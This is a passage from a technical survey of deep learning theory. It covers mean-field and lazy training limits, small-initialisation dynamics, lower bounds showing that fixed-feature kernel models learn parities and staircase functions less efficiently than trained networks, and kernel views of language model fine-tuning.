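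The theorem identifies the limit but does not show that training in that limit reaches a low loss. It also applies only to the limit, and an ordinary finite network with the standard scaling can still learn features.

### A network as a distribution over neurons

With one hidden layer, the maximal-update limit is the same as the mean-field limit, which comes from the $1/m$ prefactor. Let $\theta = (a,w)$ be the weights of one neuron and $\phi(x;\theta) = a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$ its contribution. The network's output is then an average over neurons,

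$$f(x) = \int \phi(x;\theta)\,d\rho(\theta),$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of their weights. Several groups studied this limit in 2018, including Mei, Montanari and Nguyen in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks* (2018). If the step size is multiplied by $m$, each neuron moves according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \sum_i \big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\phi(x_i;\theta).$$

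The output is linear in $\rho$, so a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in $\rho$, even though the features can change by any amount. But convexity alone does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches a global minimum, because gradient descent can only move existing neurons continuously, whereas following a straight line from the current distribution to a better one removes neurons in some places and creates them in others.

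*Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (Zhang and Peyré, 2026) gives an example with no activation function. Every neuron reads only the first of two inputs and writes only to the first of two outputs, and the neurons' contributions cancel. The target sends the second input to the second output. No neuron has a gradient in a useful direction, so the neurons do not move, although the loss is convex in $\rho$ and far from its minimum. The two-unit ReLU network with both weights positive was stuck in the same way on its example at $x = -1$.

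Chizat and Bach, in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (2018), rule out such failures in the infinite-width limit by starting with neurons in every direction. They prove that if the gradient flow then converges, it converges to a global minimum. The argument uses the function

$$V(\theta) = -\sum_i \big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)\,\phi(x_i;\theta),$$

which is the rate at which the loss changes when a few neurons with weights $\theta$ are added. For a ReLU network, if $V$ is not negative anywhere, convexity implies that the loss is already minimal. Suppose instead that $V$ is negative in some direction. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's weights by $c$ multiplies its contribution by $c^2$, so neurons that point in this direction grow. If the neurons initially cover all directions, some always remain close to it, and the distribution cannot have settled.

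The theorem gives no rate. The neurons near a useful direction may be a tiny fraction of the total and may take arbitrarily long to have a significant effect. The theorem also assumes convergence, which the squared-loss coupling proofs establish.

For linear networks, Zhang and Peyré do obtain a convergence rate. If all weights start as independent Gaussians with variance $\sigma^2$, then in the infinite-width limit the gap between the loss and its minimum falls at least as fast as $e^{-4\sigma^2\kappa t}$, where $\kappa$ is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz constant of the loss as a function of the overall linear map. A finite network achieves nearly the same rate with a width only proportional to the number of inputs plus outputs. The proof doesn't carry over to ReLU networks because it requires the covariance of the neurons' weights to determine how the network trains.

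### Small initial weights

The rate of Zhang and Peyré shrinks with the initial variance. Their equation for a linear network with one input, one output and a target of $y$ shows what happens as it does:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = 2\sqrt{f^2+\sigma^4}\;(y-f).$$

The factor in front of the error is the tangent kernel. With $y = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 10$, it rises from 20 to 20.1, and training is lazy. With $\sigma^2 = 0.0001$, it rises from 0.0002 to 2, a factor of 10,000. Making the initial weights smaller moves the same network from lazy training to feature learning.

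Small weights also make learning happen in steps. At first, the output grows like $\tfrac12\sigma^2e^{2yt}$, so it stays close to zero for a long time and then rises quickly, reaching half its target at about

$$t = \frac{1}{2y}\ln\frac{2y}{\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose a network has to learn two independent outputs with targets of 1 and 0.5. With $\sigma^2 = 10^{-4}$, the outputs reach half their targets at times 5.0 and 9.2. With $\sigma^2 = 10^{-8}$, the times are 9.6 and 18.4, so the plateau between the two rises roughly doubles in length. Training is still much faster than the guaranteed rate, which is only 0.0004 at $\sigma^2 = 10^{-4}$.

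Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, argue that this pattern is general. They expand a layer around zero weights instead of around its random start. If the layer is a sum over interchangeable units $w_i$, is smooth, and each unit's gradient vanishes when its own weights are zero, then the leading term is always

$$f(x) - f_0(x) \approx \sum_i w_i^\top A(x)\,w_i.$$

Here $f_0(x)$ is the output at zero weights, and the matrix $A(x)$ contains everything specific to the architecture. In an attention layer, only the value and output weights appear at this order, and the query and key weights first appear at fourth order. When the data matrices share eigenvectors, the features become active one after another, and smaller initial weights increase the time between them. The expansion is accurate only while the weights are small, so it describes early training better than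 late training. It also excludes ReLU, which is not smooth at zero.

### Weight decay and delayed generalisation

Weight decay of strength $\beta$ adds the term $-\beta\theta$ to the gradient flow, and this term alone would shrink all weights as $e^{-\beta t}$. In a ReLU network with $q$ layers and no biases, the tangent kernel scales as the weights to the power $2(q-1)$, so weight decay alone would shrink it as $e^{-2(q-1)\beta t}$. With two layers and $\beta = 0.0005$, the kernel would lose 63% of its size by time 1,000, whatever the width, so no fixed kernel can describe such a network over long runs.

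This slow change is part of one proposed explanation of grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. In this account, the network starts with large weights or a large output scale, and it fits the training data lazily with a kernel poorly suited to the task. Weight decay then shrinks the weights until training is no longer lazy. The network then learns useful features, and the test error falls. If the weights start $c$ times too large, the delay is about $\ln(c)/\beta$. With $c = 10$ and $\beta = 0.001$, that is 2,300 units of time, while fitting the training data may take only a few.

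If this explanation is right, the delay should get longer as weight decay gets weaker, and it should disappear if the weights start small. The explanation also requires an initial kernel that is poorly aligned with the task, which Lavie and colleagues identify as the case where changing features help most. Other delayed improvements may have different causes. The plateaus that Ziyin and colleagues describe also end suddenly, but they begin with small weights, and training loss stalls during them as well.

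### Normalisation, adaptive optimisers and long training

A normalisation layer rescales the values that pass through it to a standard size. Multiplying the weights $w$ that feed such a layer by a constant therefore leaves the output unchanged. It follows that the gradient is perpendicular to $w$, and that it halves when $w$ doubles. By Pythagoras, each gradient step lengthens the weights:

$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2 = \|w_t\|^2 + \eta^2\|\nabla_w L\|^2.$$

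The part of the tangent kernel that comes from $w$ scales as $1/\|w\|^2$. Weight decay shortens $w$ and so raises the kernel, sometimes enough to make the step size unstable. With infinitely small steps and no weight decay, the length of $w$ does not change. Normalisation is therefore compatible with a fixed-kernel limit, and Yang's theorem on that limit covers it.

Adaptive optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp rescale each weight's gradient separately. Adam's first step, for example, uses little more than the signs of the gradient's entries. If $\psi$ stands for this entry-by-entry operation, one small step changes the output by about

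$$-\eta\,\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\psi(\nabla_\theta L).$$

For plain gradient descent, $\psi$ is the identity, and the change is a sum of kernel values multiplied by errors. For Adam, the change is a nonlinear function of the errors, even if the tangent features are frozen. Yang and Littwin (2023) prove in *Tensor Programs IVb* that wide networks trained with such optimisers still have either a feature-learning limit or a kernel limit, but the kernel limit has this nonlinear form. Adaptive steps are therefore not enough to produce feature learning. Cohen, Damian and colleagues use a central flow to analyse RMSProp at finite step sizes, and conclude that its oscillations adapt the step sizes to the local curvature and steer training towards regions where larger steps are possible.

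Long training on the logistic loss eventually breaks the coupling because the outputs keep growing. In the model $f = u\cdot v/\sqrt m$, gradient flow keeps $\lambda^2 - 4f^2/m$ constant, so if the kernel $\lambda$ starts at 2 and $f$ at 0, the kernel has grown by 41% when $f$ reaches $\sqrt m$. But the slope of the logistic loss falls as $e^{-f}$, so $f$ takes a time of order $e^{\sqrt m}$ to reach $\sqrt m$. This time is roughly 10,000 for $m = 100$ and about $10^{43}$ for $m = 10{,}000$. With small steps, only a wide enough network stays lazy for any realistic training time.

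A fall in the sharpness of the loss does not mean that the tangent features have stopped changing. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that with the cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually falls at the end of training while the largest kernel eigenvalue keeps rising. Sharpness falls because the Hessian contains the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs, which vanishes as the outputs grow.

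### Higher-order expansions and new starting points

A more direct way to let the features change is to keep more terms of the Taylor expansion. For the quadratic term to matter in a wide two-layer network with the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling, the neurons must move farther than in lazy training. If each moves a distance $m^{-1/4}$, the quadratic terms add up to $m \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt m} \cdot m^{-1/2} = 1$, while the cubic terms add up to only $m^{-1/4}$. If the linear terms all had the same sign, they would add up to $m^{1/4}$ and dominate. Giving the movements random signs makes most of the linear terms cancel. Bai and Lee used such randomisation in 2019 to study networks whose leading behaviour is quadratic. The quadratic model's features depend on its weights, but its loss is no longer convex in those weights, so proving convergence needs a new argument.

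Huang and Yau instead write an equation for the kernel itself. By the chain rule, under gradient flow on the squared loss,

$$\frac{d}{dt}K(x,x') = \sum_j r_j\,K_3(x,x',x_j), \qquad K_3(x,x',x_j) = \nabla_\theta K(x,x')\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_j;\theta),$$

where $r_j$ is the error on example $j$. The quantity $K_3$ changes at a rate given by a fourth-order one, $K_4$, and so on. This hierarchy is exact for smooth networks but never ends in general, so to use it one has to freeze some level. Freezing $K$ gives back the linearised model, and freezing $K_3$ allows a first correction. For $f = u\cdot v/\sqrt m$ the hierarchy closes, because $K_3 = 4f/m$ and $K_4 = 4\lambda/m$. In general, cutting it off works when the higher levels are small, as in wide networks whose kernel changes a little. Because the hierarchy describes infinitely small steps, it also misses the catapult.

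Yang and Hu note that, by their theorem, natural higher-order versions of kernel gradient descent cannot be infinite-width limits under any of the scalings they consider. Quadratic models and truncated hierarchies therefore approximate finite networks, or training that lasts longer as the width grows.

Another option is to keep the linear model but move its starting point. Fort and colleagues showed experimentally that linearising after a few epochs of normal training makes the surrogate much more accurate, and its loss is again convex for the rest of training. Philip Long studied the kernel at the end of training, the "after kernel". Both approaches describe features that a network has already learned, without explaining how it learned them.

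### Convergence results from 2026

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) proves the broadest recent theorem, without using a surrogate. The theorem covers networks built from feedforward, convolutional, attention and normalisation layers, including transformers that normalise before each block. For almost every starting point, gradient descent with a suitable finite step size converges to the neighbourhood of a stationary point. The permitted step size depends on the depth and the narrow layers, not on the width of the widest layer.

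Wang replaces the uniform Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition with an inequality whose constant depends on the current weights. The activations must be analytic, meaning that a power series represents them near every point. Tanh and GELU are analytic, but ReLU is not. Wang shows that the constant is positive for almost all weights, using the fact that a nonzero analytic function can vanish only on a set of zero volume. The proof also requires a local condition on the direction of gradients relative to a nearby stationary point, but only where the gradient exceeds some threshold.

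Wang proves that every stationary point outside the exceptional set of zero volume is a global minimum. This does not prove that training succeeds, because the neighbourhood of a set of zero volume can be large. In the earlier model $f = aw$, all weights near the bad stationary point $a = w = 0$ have a small gradient and a loss near one half, so coming close to a stationary point does not ensure a low loss. The coupling proof of Du and colleagues, by contrast, shows that training reaches zero loss.

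*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) keeps a convex surrogate but restricts the architecture to two-layer networks that square the hidden values. If the columns of $W$ are the neurons' weight vectors, the output is linear in $Z = WW^\top$, so a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in $Z$. The width grows in proportion to the input dimension $d$ and the number of examples in proportion to $d^2$, so the network is large but still learns features.

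With a penalty on large weights, Martin and colleagues' equations predict a critical width somewhat below $d$. Gradient flow reaches the global minimum of the convex problem above this width and ends at a higher loss below it. These widths are far more realistic than those in the coupling theorems. But their analysis replaces the data with Gaussian measurements that have the same covariance, and it simplifies the late stage of training in ways they have not yet justified rigorously. Their simulations support the predictions.

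## What models with fixed features cannot learn efficiently

A linearised model can change how it combines its features but not the features themselves. Theorists have used this restriction to prove that, for some functions, any such model needs far more features or examples than a trained network does. The simplest proofs use only linearity, so they apply to linearised networks, infinite-width kernels and random features.

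### Counting dimensions

Suppose that a model has $p$ fixed features, so that every function it can represent lies in a space of dimension at most $p$. Let there be $N$ possible targets, each with an average square of 1 over the inputs, and any two uncorrelated. The best approximation to a target is its projection onto the model's space. If $u_1, \dots, u_p$ are orthogonal functions of unit size that span this space, the projection of a target $\varphi_i$ has squared size $\sum_k \langle u_k, \varphi_i\rangle^2$, where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the average of the product over the inputs. Now add up these numbers over all $N$ targets. Each $u_k$ contributes at most 1, because its squared components along orthogonal directions cannot exceed its own squared size. The total is therefore at most $p$, and

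$$\text{average squared error} \ge 1 - \frac{p}{N}.$$

*Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (Hsu, 2025) proves a version that allows slightly correlated targets, and traces the argument back to the early 1990s. The argument also covers kernels with infinitely many features. A kernel method trained on $n$ examples predicts with a combination of the $n$ functions $K(x, x_i)$, so $n$ takes the place of $p$. An average error of $\epsilon$ requires at least $(1-\epsilon)N$ examples and at least $(1-\epsilon)N$ features.

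The standard example is learning a parity, the product of $k$ out of $d$ random input bits that are each $+1$ or $-1$. Multiplying two different parities gives the product of the bits that occur in only one of them, which averages to zero, so different parities are uncorrelated. With $d = 30$ and $k = 3$, there are 4,060 parities, and a model with fixed features needs at least 3,654 features and 3,654 examples to reach an average error of 0.1. With $k = 10$, there are 30 million parities. In principle, about a dozen examples would usually be enough to identify the bits when $k = 3$, because each noiseless label rules out about half of the remaining candidates.

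The bound applies to the average over targets, so a model whose features include a particular parity can still learn that parity easily. But the infinite-width kernel of a fully connected network treats all input coordinates alike, so its expected error is the same for all 4,060 parities and the bound applies to each of them.

A network can represent a parity with few units, but finding out which bits the parity depends on is hard. The sum of three $\pm 1$ bits is $-3$, $-1$, $1$ or $3$, and their product is then $-1$, $1$, $-1$ or $1$, respectively. A constant and three units that switch on at different values of the sum reproduce the product exactly. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) gives the general construction, which uses $k+1$ features for a parity of $k$ bits.

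### Parities are hard for networks too

The count does not show whether a trained network does better. Consider a hidden unit with weights $w$, a smooth activation $\sigma$ and the target $x_1x_2x_3$. The labels contribute a term to the gradient for $w_3$ that is proportional to the average of $x_1x_2x_3 \cdot x_3\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)$, which for small weights is about $\sigma'''(0)\,w_1w_2$. If the weights start at about $1/\sqrt d$, this term is of order $1/d$. An average over $n$ examples has random error of order $1/\sqrt n$, so it takes about $d^2$ examples to detect the term.

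Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) reach the same estimate in *SGD learning on neural networks*. They conclude that SGD with a new example at every step takes about $d^{k-1}$ steps to learn a parity on $k$ bits, which is only one power of $d$ better than a kernel. Other guarantees for networks on uniform inputs are no better than the kernel's count. For example, the one in *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) needs order $d^k$ examples. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) prove in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with small perturbations, learns nothing useful about any fixed parity above a minimum size.

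Some proofs therefore change the input distribution. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) shows that under certain input distributions gradient descent learns sparse parities that linear methods cannot learn efficiently. For example, suppose half of the inputs are uniform and the other half have all three relevant bits equal. In that second half the label equals each relevant bit, so each of these bits has a correlation of one half with the label overall, and gradient descent can find them easily. A model with $p$ fixed features still has to fit the uniform half, where the earlier count applies, so its average error is at least $\tfrac12(1 - p/4060)$. The count of examples doesn't carry over in the same way, because the relevant bits can now be identified from the training inputs.

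### Targets that can be learned in stages

It is also possible to keep the inputs uniform and change the target. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare $x_1x_2x_3$ with the staircase function

$$h(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3.$$

The first term gives $w_1$ a gradient of about $\sigma'(0)$, whatever the dimension, so the network soon learns $x_1$. The second term gives $w_2$ a gradient of about $\sigma''(0)\,w_1$, which is no longer small once $w_1$ has grown. The third term then gives $w_3$ a gradient roughly proportional to $w_1w_2$, so learning each bit helps the network learn the next.

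The easier terms do not help a model with fixed features learn the cubic term. The squared size of $h$ is 3, so a 10% error leaves at most 0.3 for the cubic term. By the dimension count, the number of examples must then be at least 70% of the number of sets of three bits. The table gives the number of examples needed for a 10% error, with values for $d = 1{,}000$.

| Target | Any model with fixed features | SGD on a two-layer network |
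|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ | order $d^3$; at least 116 million | order $d$ |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | order $d^3$; at least 150 million | more than order $d$; about $d^2$ |

The order $d$ in the table omits a large constant factor. With $P$ relevant bits, the proof for two-layer networks gives a factor of order $e^{e^P}$, about 530 million for $P = 3$. If all other constants are 1, the guarantee for the network beats the lower bound for kernels only when $d$ exceeds about 67,000. Abbe and colleagues also have to exclude some symmetric staircases, on which training gets stuck.

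Their 2023 paper extends the idea to targets with larger gaps. The leap of a target is the largest number of new bits that any term adds, when the terms are ordered to make this number as small as possible. The staircase has leap 1 and the isolated parity has leap 3. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD needs about $d$ steps for leap 1 and about $d^{L-1}$ steps for a leap $L$ of 2 or more. If the target is the product of $2k$ bits, adding the product of the first $k$ bits to it would then reduce the steps from $d^{2k-1}$ to $d^{k-1}$. They prove the conjecture for some functions of Gaussian inputs, but with modified training that fits one layer at a time and constrains the weights. In an experiment with ordinary SGD, 100 bits and 300 hidden units, the test error fell in stages, with long plateaus before the larger leaps.

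In 2019, Allen-Zhu and Li's *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* proved a separation between residual networks and kernel methods, based on similar hierarchical learning. The targets have the form $F(x) + \alpha\,G(F(x))$, where the second term is a small correction that depends on the output of a simpler function $F$. A three-layer residual network can learn $F$ first and use it to learn $G$. A kernel method has to learn the whole composition at once, and for some of these targets its test error is much larger with the same number of examples.

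### A single neuron

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, prove a lower bound for a target as simple as a single ReLU unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(w^*\cdot x + b^*)$, with Gaussian inputs. They begin with a linear target whose weight vector has length 1. If the features are at most $d/2$ random linear functions, the squared error is almost certainly at least $1/4$, because the target's direction is unlikely to lie close to the features' span.

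For the ReLU unit, the proof adds up about $6d^2$ units that share a weight vector but have different biases, to form a wave that rises and falls quickly along one direction. If the direction is random, the wave has an exponentially small correlation with any fixed function, so fixed features with moderate coefficients cannot approximate it. If the features could closely approximate every unit, they could also approximate the sum, so there must be at least one unit they cannot closely approximate.

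The theorem concerns a weight vector of length $d^3$ and some bias of at most $6d^4+1$. If $p$ features with coefficients $u_i$ approximate this unit to a squared error of $1/50$, then

$$p \cdot \max_i |u_i| \ge \frac{e^{cd}}{200\,d^4}$$

for some constant $c > 0$. The features can be almost any functions chosen without knowledge of the target, including the on/off features of a pseudo-network.

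The theorem gives a lower bound on the number of features times the largest coefficient, so it doesn't exclude a small model with enormous coefficients, although Yehudai and Shamir conjecture that the number of features alone must be large. It also applies only to extremely accurate approximations, so it doesn't exclude a rough approximation with few features. Dividing the target by $d^3$ gives a unit with a weight vector of length 1 and an allowed squared error of $1/(50d^6)$, which is about $3\times10^{-11}$ for $d = 30$.

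Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, determine how closely models with fixed features can approximate a target when inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$. Their bound for kernel methods covers any kernel whose value stays the same when both inputs rotate together, such as the infinite-width kernel of a fully connected network of any depth. If the number of examples is well below $d^{\ell+1}$, the error is at least the part of the target that no polynomial of degree $\ell$ can fit. The learning curves discussed earlier show the same stages for kernel regression, but this bound also covers other losses and penalties, and it holds for each target separately. Finite width imposes a similar limit even with unlimited data. With between $d^\ell$ and $d^{\ell+1}$ hidden units, random features fit polynomials up to degree $\ell$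 and tangent features up to degree $\ell+1$. In simulations with $d = 30$ and $50$, tangent features predicted a sum of cubic functions no better than a constant did.

We can calculate these limits for a ReLU unit with a weight vector of length 1 and no bias by expanding the unit in orthogonal polynomials. The errors are percentages of the unit's average squared output.

| Number of examples | Highest degree fitted | Smallest possible error |
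|---|---|---|
| between $d$ and $d^2$ | 1 | 18% |
| between $d^2$ and $d^3$ | 2 | 2.3% |
| between $d^3$ and $d^4$ | 3 | 2.3% |
| between $d^4$ and $d^5$ | 4 | 0.9% |

A kernel can learn most of a ReLU unit from its linear and quadratic parts, but the error then falls very slowly. On the target $x_1^3 - 3x_1$, which has no linear or quadratic part, no such kernel does better than predicting a constant until the number of examples approaches $d^3$.

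Misiakiewicz and Montanari contrast this with a single-unit network. If its activation is smooth, bounded and strictly increasing, and the target is another unit of the same kind, gradient descent learns the target from order $d\log d$ examples. A very wide network in the lazy regime cannot bring the error to zero with any polynomial number of examples, so adding units seems to make learning harder. They attribute this to the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling rather than the width, since the mean-field limit removes the obstacle. The comparison also favors the single unit, because its form matches the target exactly.

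### Finding the direction in one step

A wide network can also find the relevant direction quickly. Suppose that the labels are $y = g(w^*\cdot x)$, with Gaussian inputs and a weight vector $w^*$ of length 1. Integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,x] = \mathbb{E}\big[g'(w^*\cdot x)\big]\,w^*.$$

From a suitable random start, the first gradient step moves each hidden weight vector by roughly a multiple of the average of $y\,x$ over the examples, so the step has a component along $w^*$ if the average slope $\mathbb{E}[g']$ is not zero. Ba et al. (2022), among others, analysed this case for a network trained with one large step on the hidden weights, then ridge regression on the output weights.

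Lobo and colleagues calculate what this step does to the kernel of the last-layer features. If $k_0$ is the kernel before the step, the kernel afterwards is approximately

$$k_1(x,x') = k_0\big(\Gamma^{1/2}x,\ \Gamma^{1/2}x'\big), \qquad \Gamma = A\,I + B\,w^*w^{*\top}.$$

The network behaves like one that kept its random features but received inputs stretched along $w^*$. In a large network, $A$ is close to 1, while $B$ grows with the step size $\eta$ as $\eta^2/d$. If $A = 1$ and $B = 99$, each input's component along $w^*$ becomes ten times as large.

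The method fails if the average slope is zero, as it is for $g(z) = z^2-1$. Damian and co-workers (2022) modify the first step so that it can also use the quadratic part of a target. For polynomials of degree $q$ that depend on a few directions, they prove that about $d^2$ examples are enough, compared with $d^q$ for a kernel. Both methods train the layers separately, so the results show that gradient steps can find the relevant directions but do not describe ordinary training from start to finish.

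### A separation that holds for every input distribution

*A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, October 2026) proved that learned features can have an advantage over fixed ones without any assumption about the input distribution. Feldman and co-workers had posed this as an open question earlier that year. Parities cannot settle the question, because researchers strongly believe that standard gradient training fails on them too.

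Barzilai's input consists of $b$ blocks of $b^2$ bits. Each block has a hidden rule that requires certain bits to have certain values, and the label is $+1$ if at least one block satisfies its rule. Whatever the input distribution, a two-layer ReLU network learns the labels to any fixed expected error $\epsilon$ below $1/4$ in a time of at most

$$\exp\Big(O\big(b^{2/3}\log^2(b/\epsilon)\big)\Big).$$

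Any fixed set of features that can represent all of these functions exactly has at least $2^{cb}$ members, for some constant $c > 0$.

Training takes a single step on the hidden weights, using only the signs of the gradient and adding random noise to the biases. Because of the noise, some units respond to only a few examples, all with positive labels. After the step, such a unit's output depends on how many of a new input's bit values appeared in none of those examples. If those examples all satisfied a block's rule, the unit counts any value that breaks the rule. SGD on the output weights, a convex problem, then combines the counts into an approximation of each rule.

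The theorem answers the question in principle, but its advantage appears only for enormous inputs. If we use natural logarithms, set all constants to 1 and ignore the dependence on $\epsilon$, $b^{2/3}\log^2 b$ falls below $b$ only when $b$ exceeds about 24 million, which corresponds to more than $10^{22}$ input bits. The network's architecture also specifies which bits belong to which block. The lower bound requires an exact representation, whereas the network may make errors.

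### When the inputs already point the right way

The other lower bounds for kernels mostly assume that inputs vary equally in all directions, but real images do not vary this way. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore suggested that if the data lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, a kernel's difficulties might depend on the subspace's dimension instead of the full input dimension. The dimension matters because a general cubic polynomial has about 167 million cubic terms in 1,000 variables but only 220 in 10.

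They confirmed this in a follow-up paper, *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* The kernel's disadvantage shrinks when the target depends on the directions in which the inputs vary most. The result of Lobo and colleagues explains why. The large gradient step helps the network by stretching the inputs along $w^*$, and inputs that vary most along $w^*$ are already stretched that way. If the target depends on directions in which the inputs barely vary, the structure of the data makes the kernel's task harder. In experiments on images, adding noise to the high-frequency components hurt kernels much more than networks.

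The targets used in these separations also favour networks, because they depend on a few directions or build up in stages. The separations show that fixed features cannot explain everything networks can learn, but how much this matters for a given data set is an empirical question. The accuracy gaps measured on images vary widely.

### When fixed features do as well or better

Lazy training sometimes generalises better than feature learning. Geiger and co-workers compared the two regimes on several image data sets in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2020). Fully connected networks generally did better in the lazy regime, while convolutional networks did better when they learned features. The result for fully connected networks is consistent with the earlier finding that the infinite-width kernel outperformed a tuned fully connected network on CIFAR-10.

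Petrini and co-workers proposed an explanation for why feature learning can hurt performance in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2022). Feature learning tends to concentrate a network on a few directions, which helps if the target depends on only a few directions but makes the learned function less smooth than a kernel's prediction. If the target varies smoothly in all directions, the kernel does better. They calculated this effect for random smooth functions on a sphere, where the methods without feature learning had lower test errors even in high dimensions.

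The November 2026 experiments by Turnbull and Simon, described earlier, are a different kind of counterexample because they show that fixed features are enough for a simple form of in-context learning. In one experiment, each input consists of 47 numbers, which give seven examples of a linear function in five dimensions and a new point $x_{\text{new}}$. A simple rule that works for any linear function predicts the value at $x_{\text{new}}$ as $\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_{\text{new}})$, up to a constant. When expanded, this sum contains only products of three input numbers, so the rule is a cubic polynomial.

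This result agrees with the lower bounds. The experiments used up to 50,000 examples, more than the 18,424 cubic terms in 47 variables, so the kernel had enough data to learn a cubic rule. Turnbull and Simon add that a feature-learning model can do the same task more efficiently.

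## Linearising pretrained models for fine-tuning

The lower bounds for fixed features assume that the features were chosen without knowledge of the target. Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a small data set for a new task. The model's features often suit that task better than random features would, because the task resembles something in the large pretraining data set. Researchers have therefore linearised models around pretrained weights instead of random ones.

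The tangent features at the pretrained weights are already useful, and fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, which helps the Taylor expansion stay accurate. Because the starting weights are known, one can also compute the kernel once, before fine-tuning, and use it to predict the outcome. Earlier experiments by Fort and colleagues supported this approach, since linearising after a few epochs of training gave a much better surrogate than linearising at initialisation.

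The theorems for random initialisation don't apply to pretrained weights, which are not independent Gaussian draws. We therefore can't use the law of large numbers to find a limiting kernel, or a Gaussian density to count the units that might switch. Bounds that depend only on how fast the outputs and features change near the starting weights still hold, but we have to measure those rates for each model.

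### When fine-tuning follows its kernel

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) replace the assumption of random initialisation with one about the task. They call a task natural if the pretrained model's initial error on every example of the task tends to zero as the model gets wider. They prove that fine-tuning on a natural task shows kernel behaviour, meaning that the first-order expansion describes each change in the output and the tangent features stay close to their pretrained values. The theorem covers transformers, as long as the output stays bounded and can still change during fine-tuning.

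A small initial error has the same effect as a large scale factor $\alpha$, because the outputs need to change only a little. The initial error depends on how the task is posed. To classify a film review, one can add the prompt "It was", followed by a blank, and compare the probabilities the model gives to "great" and "terrible". This turns the task into the kind of problem the model was trained on. The older method puts a new, randomly initialised output layer on top of the model. The task then cannot be natural, because the initial error stays large however good the model is.

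The assumption is strong even with a good prompt, because it requires a very wide model to label every example correctly, and with near certainty, before any fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues suggest a test that takes little compute, though a task can pass it without being natural. The test compares two pretrained models of different widths and checks whether the wider one has the smaller error on each example.

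They also adapt the kernel to Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Its early steps depend mainly on the gradient's signs, so for one example at a time the kernel becomes

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\theta f(x')\big).$$

With larger batches, the sign of a sum of gradients is not the sum of their signs, and the formula is no longer exact.

The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a fill-in-the-blank language model with 125 million weights, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. The table gives test accuracies in percent for some of the tasks, with 64 examples per class, prompts and SGD.

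| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment (SST-2) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Customer review sentiment (CR) | 94.3 | 93.7 |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| News topic (AG News) | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| Does one sentence imply another? (MNLI) | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| The same, for image captions (SNLI) | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2 | 77.8 |

On 10 of the 14 tasks, the kernel came within 10% of fine-tuning at both training set sizes. On tasks where the gap between the two was only 3 points with a prompt, it grew to up to 16 points without one.

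Malladi and colleagues also measured the two parts of kernel behaviour, because a network can match its kernel's accuracy without following the kernel. They required the Taylor expansion, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative change in the kernel's entries to be below 2. Eight tasks consistently met both conditions. Both thresholds are loose, and a kernel that doubled in size would pass the second. The first test also uses weights found by real fine-tuning, so it checks the expansion at those weights but not whether the linearised model would have reached them.

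Malladi and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor prompts. The TREC prompt was only a colon, and for MNLI and SNLI the answer "Maybe" made the text ungrammatical. Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and three tasks do not fit the theory well. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, and RTE, which tests implication, the pretrained model was close to chance, yet the kernel did nearly as well as fine-tuning. The kernel also did well on AG News, but fine-tuning with Adam did not follow the kernel, possibly because the best step size was too large.

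### A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, do not assume that the weights stay close to their starting values. They add a penalty that keeps them there, and minimise

$$\|f_\theta(X)-y\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2.$$

In this section $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, not an eigenvalue. Let $E = \|f_{\theta_0}(X)-y\|$ be the initial error, and let $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ and $\mathrm{Lip}(\nabla f)$ be the fastest rates at which the outputs and the tangent features change with the weights near the start. Gradient flow never increases the penalised loss, so the error never exceeds $E$. The data therefore push the weights away from $\theta_0$ at a speed of at most $2\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,E$, while the penalty pulls them back at a speed of $\lambda$ times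 their distance. It follows that

$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\| \le 2\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,E\;\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}.$$

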